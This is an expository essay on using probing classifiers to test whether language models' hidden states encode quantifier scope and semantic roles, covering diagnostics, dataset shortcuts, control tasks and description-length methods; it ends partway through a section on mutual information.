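# Probing language models for scope and semantic roles: what the diagnostics of formal semantics can and cannot show

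## What are scope and semantic roles, and what is a probe?

Formal semantics is the branch of linguistics that uses logic to describe what sentences mean. On this approach, knowing what a sentence means requires at least knowing the conditions under which it would be true. Those conditions depend on both the words and how the grammar combines them. Scope and semantic roles are two kinds of structure that strongly affect these conditions. Scope concerns which quantifier or negation in a sentence applies over which, and semantic roles concern who did what to whom.

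A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from very large amounts of text. Its designers give it no rules for scope or semantic roles, but something like them might still arise inside the model. Researchers look for it with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of a sentence from the numbers the model computes while processing it.

### Scope

*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) includes "A child climbed every tree" among its test sentences. The sentence contains two quantifiers, "a" and "every", which are words that indicate how many things a statement is true of. A quantifier's scope is the part of the sentence's meaning it applies to. The sentence has two readings because, in English, either quantifier can fall within the other's scope.

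On one reading, some single child climbed all the trees:

∃x [child(x) ∧ ∀y [tree(y) → climbed(x, y)]]

In words, there is an x such that x is a child and, for every y, if y is a tree, then x climbed y. "There is" stands outside "for every", just as "a" comes before "every" in the spoken sentence. Linguists call this the surface scope reading, though some call it direct scope.

On the other reading, each tree had some child or other who climbed it:

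∀y [tree(y) → ∃x [child(x) ∧ climbed(x, y)]]

Now "for every" is on the outside, the reverse of the spoken order, so this is the inverse scope reading. It allows a different child for each tree but does not require one, though informal paraphrases often suggest that it does.

A small situation separates the two. Harris (2021), in *Acceptability Judgments at the Syntax–Semantics Interface*, uses three children called Abbey, Ben and Carol, and three trees. Suppose each child climbs one tree:

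| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey | climbed | | |
| Ben | | climbed | |
| Carol | | | climbed |

The surface reading requires a full row, meaning one child with a mark under every tree. No row is full, so this reading is false. The inverse reading is true because every column has at least one mark, which is all it requires.

Whenever the surface reading is true, the inverse reading is true as well, because a full row puts a mark in every column. Swapping the quantifiers, to give "Every child climbed a tree", reverses this relation. The surface reading now needs a mark in every row, and the inverse reading needs a full column, which guarantees those marks. (Harris's text gets the direction backwards, although the drawings beside it show the correct one.) As Ruys and Winter point out in *Quantifier Scope in Formal Linguistics*, a speaker who accepts a sentence of this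 second kind in a situation that fits the inverse reading may have only the surface reading in mind, because the situation fits that reading too.

Ruys and Winter also use a toy grammar to show why surface scope is easy to derive. "Every" relates two sets when everything in the first is also in the second, and "a" relates them when they share a member. The grammar first combines the verb with its object, so "climbed every tree" picks out the set of individuals who climbed every tree. It then combines this set with the subject, "a child", to give the surface reading, that some child belongs to the set. The grammar cannot build the other reading, but many English speakers judge "some woman admires every man" true when each man has a different admirer.

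So semanticists need a further device, and the best known is Quantifier Raising, which the linguist Robert May proposed in 1977. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (É. Kiss and Pafel, 2017) describes it as the inaudible movement of quantified phrases to the front of the sentence, at a level of structure called Logical Form. The phrases can move in either order, and each order gives one reading. Other theories do without the movement, but the sentence about the trees has the same two readings whichever theory is right.

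Negation takes scope too. LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities* gives the example "I did not find many valuable books". On the surface reading, "not" applies over "many", and the sentence means that the number of valuable books I found was not large. On the inverse reading, "many" applies over "not", and the sentence means that there were many valuable books I did not find. Suppose a library held 600 valuable books before a fire, and a librarian finds 300 of them the next day. If 300 counts as many, the surface reading is false, because the librarian found many, and the inverse reading is true, because many are still missing.

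### Semantic roles

A semantic role (or thematic role) is the part that a participant plays in the event a sentence describes. In "the tiger punched the panther", the tiger is the agent, the one who acts, and the panther is the patient, the one who undergoes the action. A grammatical role, such as subject or object, is a phrase's position in the syntax. The two often line up in English, and so it takes some care to see that they are different things. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separate them with the tiger and the panther:

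| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | tiger | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | panther | tiger | panther |
| The panther punched the tiger | panther | panther | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | tiger | panther | tiger |

Making the active sentence passive changes its subject but not the event it describes. Swapping the two nouns reverses the event without changing the construction. The panther is the subject of both middle sentences, but it is the patient in one and the agent in the other. A reader has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb to work out who punched whom.

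Common sense can sometimes reveal who did what without any help from grammar. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", we know the boy is the kicker because balls do not kick boys. Denning and colleagues therefore use what they call reversible sentences, where either participant could plausibly perform the action. In "the chef was pushed by the painter", for example, either person could equally well have pushed the other, so only the grammar shows who did.

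"Agent" and "patient" are rough labels. The linguist David Dowty made an influential proposal to replace each label with a cluster of properties, which Levin (2019) describes in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*. Typical agents are sentient, act deliberately, and cause something to happen to another participant. Typical patients change state and are acted on by another participant. The subject of "assassinate" has all the agent properties. The subject of "see" perceives something but need not intend or cause anything, and linguists often call it an experiencer. Linguists still disagree about how many roles there are and where one ends and the next begins.

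### Linguistic diagnostics

Linguists use diagnostics to find out whether a sentence has a given reading. These tests rely on speakers' judgments about whether a sentence is true, follows from another, or is acceptable.

In the simplest test, speakers judge whether a sentence is true. Krifka, in *Varieties of semantic evidence*, describes the usual procedure, in which the experimenter shows a picture or acts out a scene, presents a sentence, and asks whether it is true of the scene. If an English speaker accepts "A child climbed every tree" for the scene with the three children and their three trees, that is evidence for the inverse reading, because the surface reading is false there.

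An entailment test checks whether one sentence follows from another. "The tiger punched the panther" entails "The panther was punched by the tiger" but not "The panther punched the tiger", which establishes that the active and passive sentences assign the same roles without using the word "agent". An acceptability test checks whether a sentence sounds right. "No students have ever lived here" is fine, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) cites this contrast from earlier experiments on language models. "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that is acceptable only in certain environments, typically under negation, so its acceptability gives indirect evidence about what falls within the scope of a negative word.

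None of these tests relies on speakers' reports that a sentence is ambiguous. Ruys and Winter avoid such reports because speakers may be unable to hold two readings apart and inspect them. They prefer judgements about truth and inference, but these also need care, because a reading can seem absent merely because it is implausible. They therefore look for sentences where the reading in question would be the only sensible one. "Some inhabitant of every midwestern city participated" sounds normal, and speakers take it to mean that each city had a participant. "Someone who inhabits every midwestern city participated" sounds odd, since it seems to describe one person living in all those cities at once. Speakers do not get the sensible reading, on which each city had its own participant, and this is good evidence that the second sentence lacks it.

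Experts still disagree about particular cases. É. Kiss and Pafel list "John didn't respect many celebrities" among the sentences that have no inverse reading. The sentence about the valuable books has the same form, but LibreTexts gives it both readings. Sentences with three quantifiers are harder to settle. "Every representative of a company saw most samples" has six logically possible orders of scope, and Harris reports one published analysis that allows five of them and another that allows four. Anyone who labels such sentences with "the" correct scope therefore has to choose between disputed analyses.

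Inferring what produced a speaker's judgement also requires what Harris calls a linking hypothesis, a theory of how an observable response relates to an unobservable mental state. A speaker who says "true" might have computed the inverse reading, or might be charitably looking for any interpretation that makes the sentence true. Semanticists have argued for decades about such assumptions for people, but they have to start again for language models, because a diagnostic is defined over sentences, situations and readings. Its definition doesn't specify which pattern of numbers inside a network would count as having one reading and not the other.

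### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens. Many tokens are whole words, and others are fragments. For example, Millière notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". For each token, the model computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises it in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

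Two of the models that Denning and colleagues study, BERT and the smallest GPT-2, have 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. If each word of "the tiger punched the panther" is one token, and so is the full stop, each model produces 6 × 12 = 72 hidden states for the sentence, or 55,296 numbers. A version of Llama 2 in the same study has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

Attention heads move information between tokens, which allows the vector for "punched" to reflect who did the punching. For each token, a head assigns weights to other tokens and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. At a verb, for example, a head might give most of its weight to the verb's subject, even when many words separate the two. BERT and the smallest GPT-2 have 12 heads in each layer, and GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of 96 layers.

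Most of these models learn by next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error between this prediction and the token that actually follows. BERT instead learns to fill in missing words and can use context on both sides. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, the state at "tiger" in "the tiger was punched by the panther" cannot reflect the passive verb, which comes later. Denning and colleagues therefore take the state at the final full stop as GPT-2's representation of the whole sentence.

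### The linear probe

A standard probing study, as Millière describes it, starts with sentences labeled for some linguistic property. The researcher runs each sentence through the model, records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from that state. The model's own parameters do not change during this process.

The simplest classifier in wide use is the linear probe,

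p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b holds one constant for each label. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

A probe that tests whether the tiger is the agent might use the labels "agent" and "patient" and read hidden states of 768 numbers. It then has 2 × 768 weights in W and 2 constants in b, or 1,538 adjustable numbers in all. If a sentence gets a score of 2 for "agent" and 0 for "patient", softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Training repeatedly adjusts W and b to lower the average of −log(probability of the correct label). For this sentence, the penalty is about 0.13 if the tiger is the agent and about 2.13 if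 it is the patient, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

With two labels, the decision depends only on which side of a flat boundary h falls, which limits what the probe can compute. In the four sentences about the tiger and the panther, the tiger is the agent in one of the two that mention it first and in one of the two passives, so neither noun order nor voice alone predicts its role better than chance. A linear probe that received only these two facts, as separate numbers, could classify at most three of the four sentences correctly. To classify all four, it needs a state in which the two facts have already been combined. Probes with hidden layers can do more of the combining themselves.

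Researchers score the probe on held-out sentences, which were not used to train it. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of labels the probe gets right. With equal numbers of agents and patients, guessing gives 50 per cent. Training a separate probe for each layer shows where in the model the property is easiest to read off.

Suppose a probe gets 95 per cent of the held-out sentences right. The tiger's role is then decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the hidden states. But it is unclear what, if anything, this shows about the model's grasp of a sentence. The model might encode the role only for sentences much like these, and not in a form general enough to cover new verbs and constructions. It might also not use the information when it predicts the next word. Even if it did, one could doubt whether this is what a linguist means by representing an agent.

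## How does a test from formal semantics become a fair probing task?

A probe that gets the tiger's role right 95 per cent of the time may be detecting the role or only something correlated with it. If the tiger always came first when it was the agent and later when it was not, word order alone would be enough for a perfect score. A probing task is fair to the extent that nothing simpler than the structure under test predicts the labels. Fairness depends mostly on how the researcher builds the dataset, and it is much harder to achieve for scope than for roles.

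### From a diagnostic to a dataset

The researcher first needs a contrast, which the entailment test supplies for semantic roles. An active sentence and its passive should get the same label, and a version with the two nouns swapped should get a different one.

In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) turned this contrast into a yes-or-no question. Their probe receives a vector for a whole sentence, plus the identity of one noun and one verb from it, and predicts whether the noun is the agent of the verb. For "professor", "help" and "the professor helped the student", the correct answer is yes. The networks they studied are older than today's transformers, but the same design can also be used on transformers.

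To get labeled sentences, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program that starts from a description of an event, chooses a construction, and then writes the sentence, so the correct label is known from the start. The alternative, natural text annotated by people, is more varied, but a probe can often predict the labels from the words alone.

Researchers must next choose which hidden state to probe, and a bad choice can make the task impossible. When a left-to-right model processes a noun that comes before its verb, it has not yet seen the verb, so a probe's failure at that noun would not be evidence about how the model represents roles. Researchers therefore probe a later token, or give the probe two states, one for the verb and one for the noun. Those who want to report the best layer should choose it on a separate set of sentences, because the highest of twelve test scores is probably high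 partly by luck.

The form of the question also limits the choice of probe. A linear probe adds a score from the sentence vector to a score from the noun and verb. If "professor" gets a higher score than "student" with the verb "help", it does so in every sentence, so the probe can never rank the professor higher in one sentence and the student higher in another. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used a probe with one hidden layer.

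Finally, the researcher divides the items into training and test sets. Ettinger and colleagues used 4,000 items for training and 1,000 for testing. They reserved some noun-verb combinations for the test set, so that memorizing that professors tend to help, for example, would not help the probe there. Every word still appeared in training, because the probe had to learn which word each code stood for, so the test covers new combinations of familiar words. Holding out the words themselves would be a stricter test, but it would require a different form of question.

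### Shortcuts in role tasks

In natural sentences, the words alone often reveal which noun is the doer. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took the verb, subject and object from natural sentences, shuffled them, and asked people which noun was the doer. Given "chewed bone dog", for example, one picks the dog. English speakers were right about 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained classifiers on static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. The classifiers reached a median accuracy of 87 per cent across 30 languages, and between 82 and 91 per cent on three collections of English text. A probe could therefore score 90 per cent on natural sentences without any information about their structure.

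Two shortcuts can help a model identify the agent. One is animacy, because living things are agents more often than inanimate things are. The other is plausibility, which also depends on the verb. For example, "The map baffled the traveler" is more plausible than "The traveler baffled the map". Reversible sentences address both problems, but they are rare in natural text. Only 88 of the 1,090 English triads that Mahowald and colleagues sorted by animacy had two animate nouns, and some of those, such as "Johnson deployed troops", are not really reversible. To get reversible sentences, Ettinger and colleagues restricted their program to human nouns and to verbs that could take any of them as subject or object. Pairing each sentence with a copy in which the two nouns are swapped also helps. Even if professors help students more often than the reverse, each is then the agent equally often in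 the dataset.

Reversible sentences still allow shortcuts based on grammar. In the table below, the chef is always the agent. The "first noun" rule picks the first participant as the agent. The "by" rule picks the second participant if the sentence contains "by", and otherwise the first. The "was" rule does the same with "was".

| Sentence | Animacy | First noun | "By" rule | "Was" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
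| The chef chopped the onion | right | right | right | right |
| The chef pushed the painter | no help | right | right | right |
| The painter was pushed by the chef | no help | wrong | right | right |
| It was the painter that the chef pushed | no help | wrong | wrong | right |
| The chef pushed the painter by the door | no help | right | wrong | right |
| It was the chef that pushed the painter | no help | right | right | wrong |

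Any of the rules solves a dataset of sentences like the first. In reversible active sentences like the second, animacy no longer identifies the agent, but word order still does. If the researcher adds passives, the first-noun rule falls to chance, but the "by" rule gets everything right, a trick that Denning and colleagues point out. Adding the next two sentences reduces the "by" rule to chance as well, because one puts the agent second without using "by" and the other uses "by" to introduce a place. However, the "was" rule gets all four of these reversible sentences right. It fails on the last sentence, but it is still right about four of the five.

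For any fixed list of constructions, some rule can find the agent by identifying the construction and looking up the agent's position in it. A longer list makes such a rule harder for a simple probe to learn, but it is better to test the probe on constructions that were absent from its training. Denning and colleagues, for example, use twelve constructions and hold out two at a time. Failure on held-out constructions is harder to interpret than success, because the model may encode roles in a general form even though the probe has learned something specific to its training constructions.

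Ettinger and colleagues also check for giveaways with a bag-of-words baseline, which replaces the sentence vector with the average of the sentence's word vectors and so loses word order. If a probe still beats chance, the words themselves must predict the labels. In an earlier dataset by other researchers, a bag-of-words model got 70 per cent on a task about word order, which it should not have been able to do. On Ettinger and colleagues' data, it got 51.3 per cent for roles. But the check only catches shortcuts that work without word order. A sentence and its twin contain the same words, so the baseline would also be at chance on a dataset of actives and passives that the "by" rule solves perfectly.

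Another approach is to leave the shortcut in the training data and test the probe where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, did this for grammatical roles. They trained probes to tell subjects from objects in ordinary sentences, with 864 examples of each, and then tested them on nouns in unexpected roles, as in "The onion chopped the chef". The probes were accurate from the lowest layers of BERT onwards for nouns in their usual role, but only in the later layers for nouns in unexpected roles. This difference does not show up in the average over all nouns, because most nouns in natural text are in their usual role.

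Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether a noun's rough position in the sentence could explain the result. They scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. These probes performed close to chance on nouns in the unexpected role, so rough position alone does not explain the result. A similar check would be useful for semantic roles, but it would also need passives, since the subject of an active sentence is usually the agent.

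### One string, two readings

Ettinger and colleagues' second task, on negation, comes closer to testing scope. The probe has to determine whether a given verb is negated, as "help" is but "sleep" is not in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". The adverbs prevent the probe from just checking whether "not" stands next to the verb, and some adverbs appear only in the test data. The bag-of-words baseline scored 50.9 per cent, while three of the four other networks scored between 96 and 99 per cent. But Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these networks link "not" to the next verb, however many adverbs come between, which would also be a shortcut.

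At least each of those sentences has only one reading. Semanticists are often most interested in sentences with two, and these create a problem that roles do not. This may be one reason why such work is scarce. Marro's *Probing for Compositionality in LLMs* reviewed 21 probing studies and found far more on roles and syntax than on the logical structure of whole sentences.

A model computes its hidden states only from the string of tokens, so "A child climbed every tree" produces the same hidden states whether the speaker meant the surface or the inverse reading. If a dataset contains the sentence twice, once with each label, the probe receives identical input and gives the same answer both times, so its accuracy on the pair is 50 per cent however good the model is. Its training loss on the pair is lowest when it assigns each label a probability of one half, which gives an average loss of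 −log(0.5), or about 0.69. But swapping the agent and patient of "the tiger punched the panther" changes the string, so the hidden states can differ.

A researcher can add context that settles which reading of an ambiguous sentence is intended. After "Each tree had a different climber", a reader will take "A child climbed every tree" in its inverse reading. But a probe could then predict the label from the word "different". To control for this, a researcher can vary the wording, hold out some contexts, and check how well a probe does from the context alone. Even then, it is hard to tell whether a model's state encodes the inverse reading or only records that the climbers were different children, because both describe the same situation.

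Putting the context after the sentence doesn't help. In a left-to-right model, later words can't change the states for "A child climbed every tree", so the probe has to read a token after the disambiguating words, and it can again learn the label from those words. BERT can revise the earlier states, but it uses the same words to do so, so the problem remains. É. Kiss and Pafel give a subtler example, "Some student admires every professor, but John doesn't", where the added clause rules out all but the surface reading without mentioning who is the same or different. A probe could still learn to associate "but John doesn't" with the surface label.

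**Unambiguous sentences.** Another option is to train the probe on sentences with one reading and apply it to sentences with two. The two sentences about midwestern cities would be candidates, since speakers give the one with "someone who inhabits" the surface reading and the one with "some inhabitant of" the inverse reading. But a probe can detect the wording that makes a sentence unambiguous, and one trained on this pair might detect only the relative clause. Smaller differences in wording are better. According to É. Kiss and Pafel, "Every senator on a key congressional committee voted for the amendment" has both readings, and changing "every" to "each" leaves only the inverse one. A careful dataset would use several such sources of unambiguity and hold one out, as a role dataset holds out constructions. An ambiguous test sentence would still have no correct label, so the researcher would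 need something else to compare the probe's output with.

People usually settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and a researcher can use that reading as the label. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* to test models' answers to questions, but the same labels could be used for probes. They started from logic puzzles in a law school admission test, wrote a statement to fit each of the two readings of each ambiguous sentence, and asked people which statement was more likely. After they dropped sentences with less than 75 per cent agreement, 153 remained. People preferred the surface reading for 112 of these and the inverse reading for 41, so always answering "surface" would be right 73 per cent of the time.

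Preferences between readings also depend heavily on plausibility. Kamath and colleagues contrast "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" with "Every conference attendee attended a networking event". The grammar is the same, but we imagine many burgers and a single event. A probe could therefore predict the preferred reading from the last noun. To see how well models could identify that reading without the ambiguous sentence, Kamath and colleagues showed them only the statements describing its two readings. GPT-4 still chose the statement that people preferred 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probing study would ideally use pairs of sentences that share their nouns but differ in the preferred reading.

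**The model's own behavior.** The label could also come from what the model predicts next. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can mean that he has two regular contacts or that he meets some pair or other each time. "He likes those two professors" continues the first reading, which is the inverse one, and "It's a different pair each time" continues the second. Kamath and colleagues compare the probabilities a model gives to two such follow-ups, F1 for the inverse reading and F2 for the surface reading. Since a model might favor one follow-up for irrelevant reasons, such as its length, they repeat the comparison after a similar control sentence that allows only F1. Their score is

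α = log[P(F1 | control) / P(F2 | control)] − log[P(F1 | ambiguous) / P(F2 | ambiguous)]

Suppose F1 is 20 times as probable as F2 after the control sentence (for example, "Bachi usually meets the same two professors"), but only twice as probable after the ambiguous sentence. Then α = log 20 − log 2, or about 2.3. A positive α means that F2 becomes more probable relative to F1 when the sentence allows the surface reading.

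The model's preference for one follow-up is a useful label for a probe because it comes from the same model as the hidden states. But this also makes success less impressive. The model computes those probabilities from its hidden states, so the information must be in them in some form. The open question is whether a simple probe can find it and whether it concerns scope. Probabilities are also better labels than sampled text, because a model that samples may continue the same sentence differently each time, which would again give one string two labels.

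None of these labels is as clean as a role label. The most convincing design would probably combine two of them by training a probe on several kinds of unambiguous sentence and then checking whether its output on ambiguous sentences predicts which follow-ups the model gives higher probability.

### The entailment trap

Whatever the label, a researcher may want to check it against judgments of truth, and here the logic of the quantifiers gets in the way. Because the "some over every" reading entails the "every over some" reading, no scene makes the first true and the second false. Which of them is the inverse reading depends on the order of the words:

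| Sentence | Only the surface reading is true | Only the inverse reading is true |
|---|---|---|
| A child climbed every tree | impossible | a different child climbed each tree |
| Every child climbed a tree | each child climbed a different tree | impossible |
| Exactly three children climbed a tree | three children climbed, each a different tree | three children climbed the oak and two others the elm |

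This mistake is easy to make because sentences like "every farmer owns a donkey" are popular examples, and truth judgments can never isolate their inverse reading. Kamath and colleagues introduce scope with this sentence and pair it with the statements "Each farmer has a different donkey" and "All farmers have the same donkey". The first statement rules out the inverse reading. The second is compatible with both readings, since farmers who share a donkey each own one. Someone who chooses it might have computed the inverse reading, or might have kept the surface reading and thought a shared donkey more likely.

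The third sentence in the table uses "exactly three", one of the remedies that Ruys and Winter describe, so that neither reading entails the other. In the scene with the oak and the elm, five children climbed a tree, so the surface reading is false, but exactly three climbed the oak, so the inverse reading is true. Another remedy is to negate the sentence, which reverses the entailment. If each man admires a different woman, "It is not the case that every man admires some woman" is false on the reading that gives "every" scope over "some" and true on the other. But Ruys and Winter warn that speakers' judgments about such sentences have proved insecure.

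They also discuss a test with pronouns. "Every man admires some woman. She is really smart" sounds fine, and "she" seems to need one particular woman, which the inverse reading provides. If we change the first sentence to "Every man admires some woman he knows", with "he" standing for each man in turn, the second sounds odd because the woman now varies with the man and "she" has no particular woman to refer to. The follow-ups about Bachi's professors rely on the same effect.

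### Which theory supplies the labels?

Linguists disagree about whether the pronoun test is about scope. É. Kiss and Pafel describe a proposal by Janet Fodor and Ivan Sag that phrases like "a student" are ambiguous in themselves. In "Every professor met a student in the syntax class", "a student" can be a quantifier, with either scope, or can refer to a particular student, much as a name would. If they are right, some sentences that a dataset labels "inverse scope" may involve no reversal of quantifiers. A probe trained on those labels might detect whether a phrase refers to a particular person instead of detecting scope.

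Roles present the same difficulty, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) measured its effect in *A Matter of Framing*. They compared three role inventories that annotators had applied to the same English sentences, so only the labels differed. The table shows how each inventory would label the chef in "The chef bought an onion", how many labels it has, and how accurate the probe was.

| Inventory | Label for the chef | Labels in English | Accuracy in English | Labels in German | Accuracy in German |
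|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | Agent | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | Buyer | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

PropBank numbers the participants of each verb. Its annotators tried to keep the numbers consistent across similar verbs, and Arg0 and Arg1 roughly match Dowty's typical agents and patients. VerbNet groups verbs into classes by their grammatical behavior and uses about 30 roles with general definitions. FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe, and each kind has its own roles, such as Buyer, Seller and Money for a purchase. The German scores are lower, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute to the smaller amount of data (about 5,500 labeled participants, against 23,900 in English).

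The accuracies are hard to compare, because choosing among 189 labels is not the same task as choosing among 5. Kuznetsov and Gurevych were more interested in where in the model the probes found the information. They used a multilingual version of BERT and gave the probe one vector for the verb and one for the participant. Each vector is a weighted sum of the token's hidden states at all layers,

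e = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + sₘhₘ)

where hₗ is the state at layer l, the weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts the weights along with the probe, so a large weight marks a layer that was useful for the task. For comparison, Kuznetsov and Gurevych also trained probes for simpler properties, such as the identity of a word or its syntactic relation to another.

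For the participant, the probe weighted the layers similarly with all three inventories, relying mostly on those useful for syntax. For the verb, it again relied on those layers with English PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet it relied more on lower layers, which were useful for identifying words. This makes sense, because labeling roles in VerbNet or FrameNet requires knowing which class or situation the verb belongs to. A claim that "BERT encodes semantic roles in its syntactic layers" would therefore depend partly on using PropBank.

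Probing results can differ even between role inventories with the same name. German PropBank uses the same numbered labels as English PropBank, but the probe's weights for the verb looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Other researchers had converted German PropBank's annotations semi-automatically from FrameNet labels, and the numbers are consistent only within each kind of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest that this led the probe to use the verb's meaning.

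Kuznetsov and Gurevych also probed for properties instead of role labels, in the spirit of Dowty's clusters of properties. They used data from a project that rates each participant on properties such as volition, awareness and change of state. In "I saw a cat", VerbNet makes "I" an Experiencer, while the ratings record how deliberate the seeing was. The researchers trained a probe to predict each of eleven ratings. The average squared error ranged from 0.47 for being sentient to 1.29 for existing as a physical object. These errors are weak evidence of which property BERT encodes best, because a probe can get a low error on a property whose ratings hardly vary by always guessing the average.

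The layer weights for the participant are more informative. For several properties, most of them typical of agents, the weights resembled those for syntactic relations. Most of these properties also tend to go with subjects, so a probe for volition might be detecting subjecthood. Reversible passives would help to separate the two. In "the painter was pushed by the chef", the painter is the subject, but any volition in the pushing is the chef's.

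## What does high probe accuracy show by itself?

High accuracy on a fair dataset doesn't show why a probe succeeds. The probe trains on thousands of examples that label the agent, while the language model gets no such labels, so the probe may have learned the task itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case in which engineers freeze an image-recognition network and train a language model to write captions from its output. The language model is then technically a probe of the image network, but the English in the captions clearly comes from the probe.

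### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "tiger" might always count as a preposition. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

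Suppose a large probe gets 92 per cent on the real task and 85 per cent on the control task, while a linear probe gets 88 and 60 per cent. Their selectivities are 7 and 28 points. The large probe is more accurate, but it does nearly as well with arbitrary labels, so the linear probe's 88 per cent is better evidence about how the model organizes its hidden states. The control task shows that the large probe could have memorized the answers, but not that it did, so we can't conclude that only 7 of its 92 points come from the model.

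Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech but 71.2 per cent on the control task. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the control task to 80.6 per cent and barely changed accuracy on real parts of speech.

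Control accuracy also depends on the model's states. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's real accuracy was 96.6 per cent, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 points. Its control accuracy must therefore have fallen to about 65 per cent, probably because words are harder to identify from that layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the related objection that the states contain the identity of each word, which helps a probe predict random labels, although control tasks rest on the assumption that nothing in the states does.

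Semantic roles need a different control task. Memorizing nouns cannot help a probe on a balanced set of reversible sentences, so the greater risk is that it memorizes whether the agent comes first or second in each construction. A suitable control would randomly choose, for each construction, whether the first or second noun is labeled "agent". With twelve constructions, there are 2¹² = 4,096 such assignments, including the correct one. If a probe learns the random assignments as easily as the correct one, it may only be recognizing constructions.

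*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts its controls in this way. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often when the state comes from early in the reasoning, so one control gives each position its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

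Even with a well-designed control, high selectivity does not by itself show that a model's states encode a property. A probe that relies on the word "by" to find the agent could do badly on random labels, and so be highly selective, without detecting roles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that high selectivity indicates that the model's states genuinely encode the property.

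### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how much training it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the two by treating probing as data compression. In this setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

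Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, and sending him one would also cost bits. In the online code, Alice therefore sends a first block of labels without using a probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | xₜᵢ₊₁, …, xₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎), for i = 1 to S − 1

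Here K is the number of possible labels, S is the number of blocks, and tᵢ is the number of labels sent after i blocks. The probe θᵢ is trained on the first tᵢ examples, and each term of the sum is the code length of the next block of labels y, given their states x.

The table shows two invented cases with 800 agent-or-patient labels. The probabilities are those the probe gives to each correct label.

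| Labels in block | Probability, clear pattern | Bits | Probability, obscure pattern | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total: 800 | | 192 | | 377 |

Both probes do equally well on the last block, so their final accuracy does not distinguish them. But the obscure pattern takes more examples to learn, which nearly doubles the length of the code.

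Voita and Titov found a case in which accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe got 93.7 per cent on real parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on random labels. Yet the online code was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but the code was never shorter for them.

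A short code shows that the probe can learn the labels from the states quickly, but shortcuts are often easy to learn too. In a dataset of actives and passives, for example, the "by" rule would also produce a short code.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether it makes sense to ask what information a hidden state contains. They measure this with mutual information,

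I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

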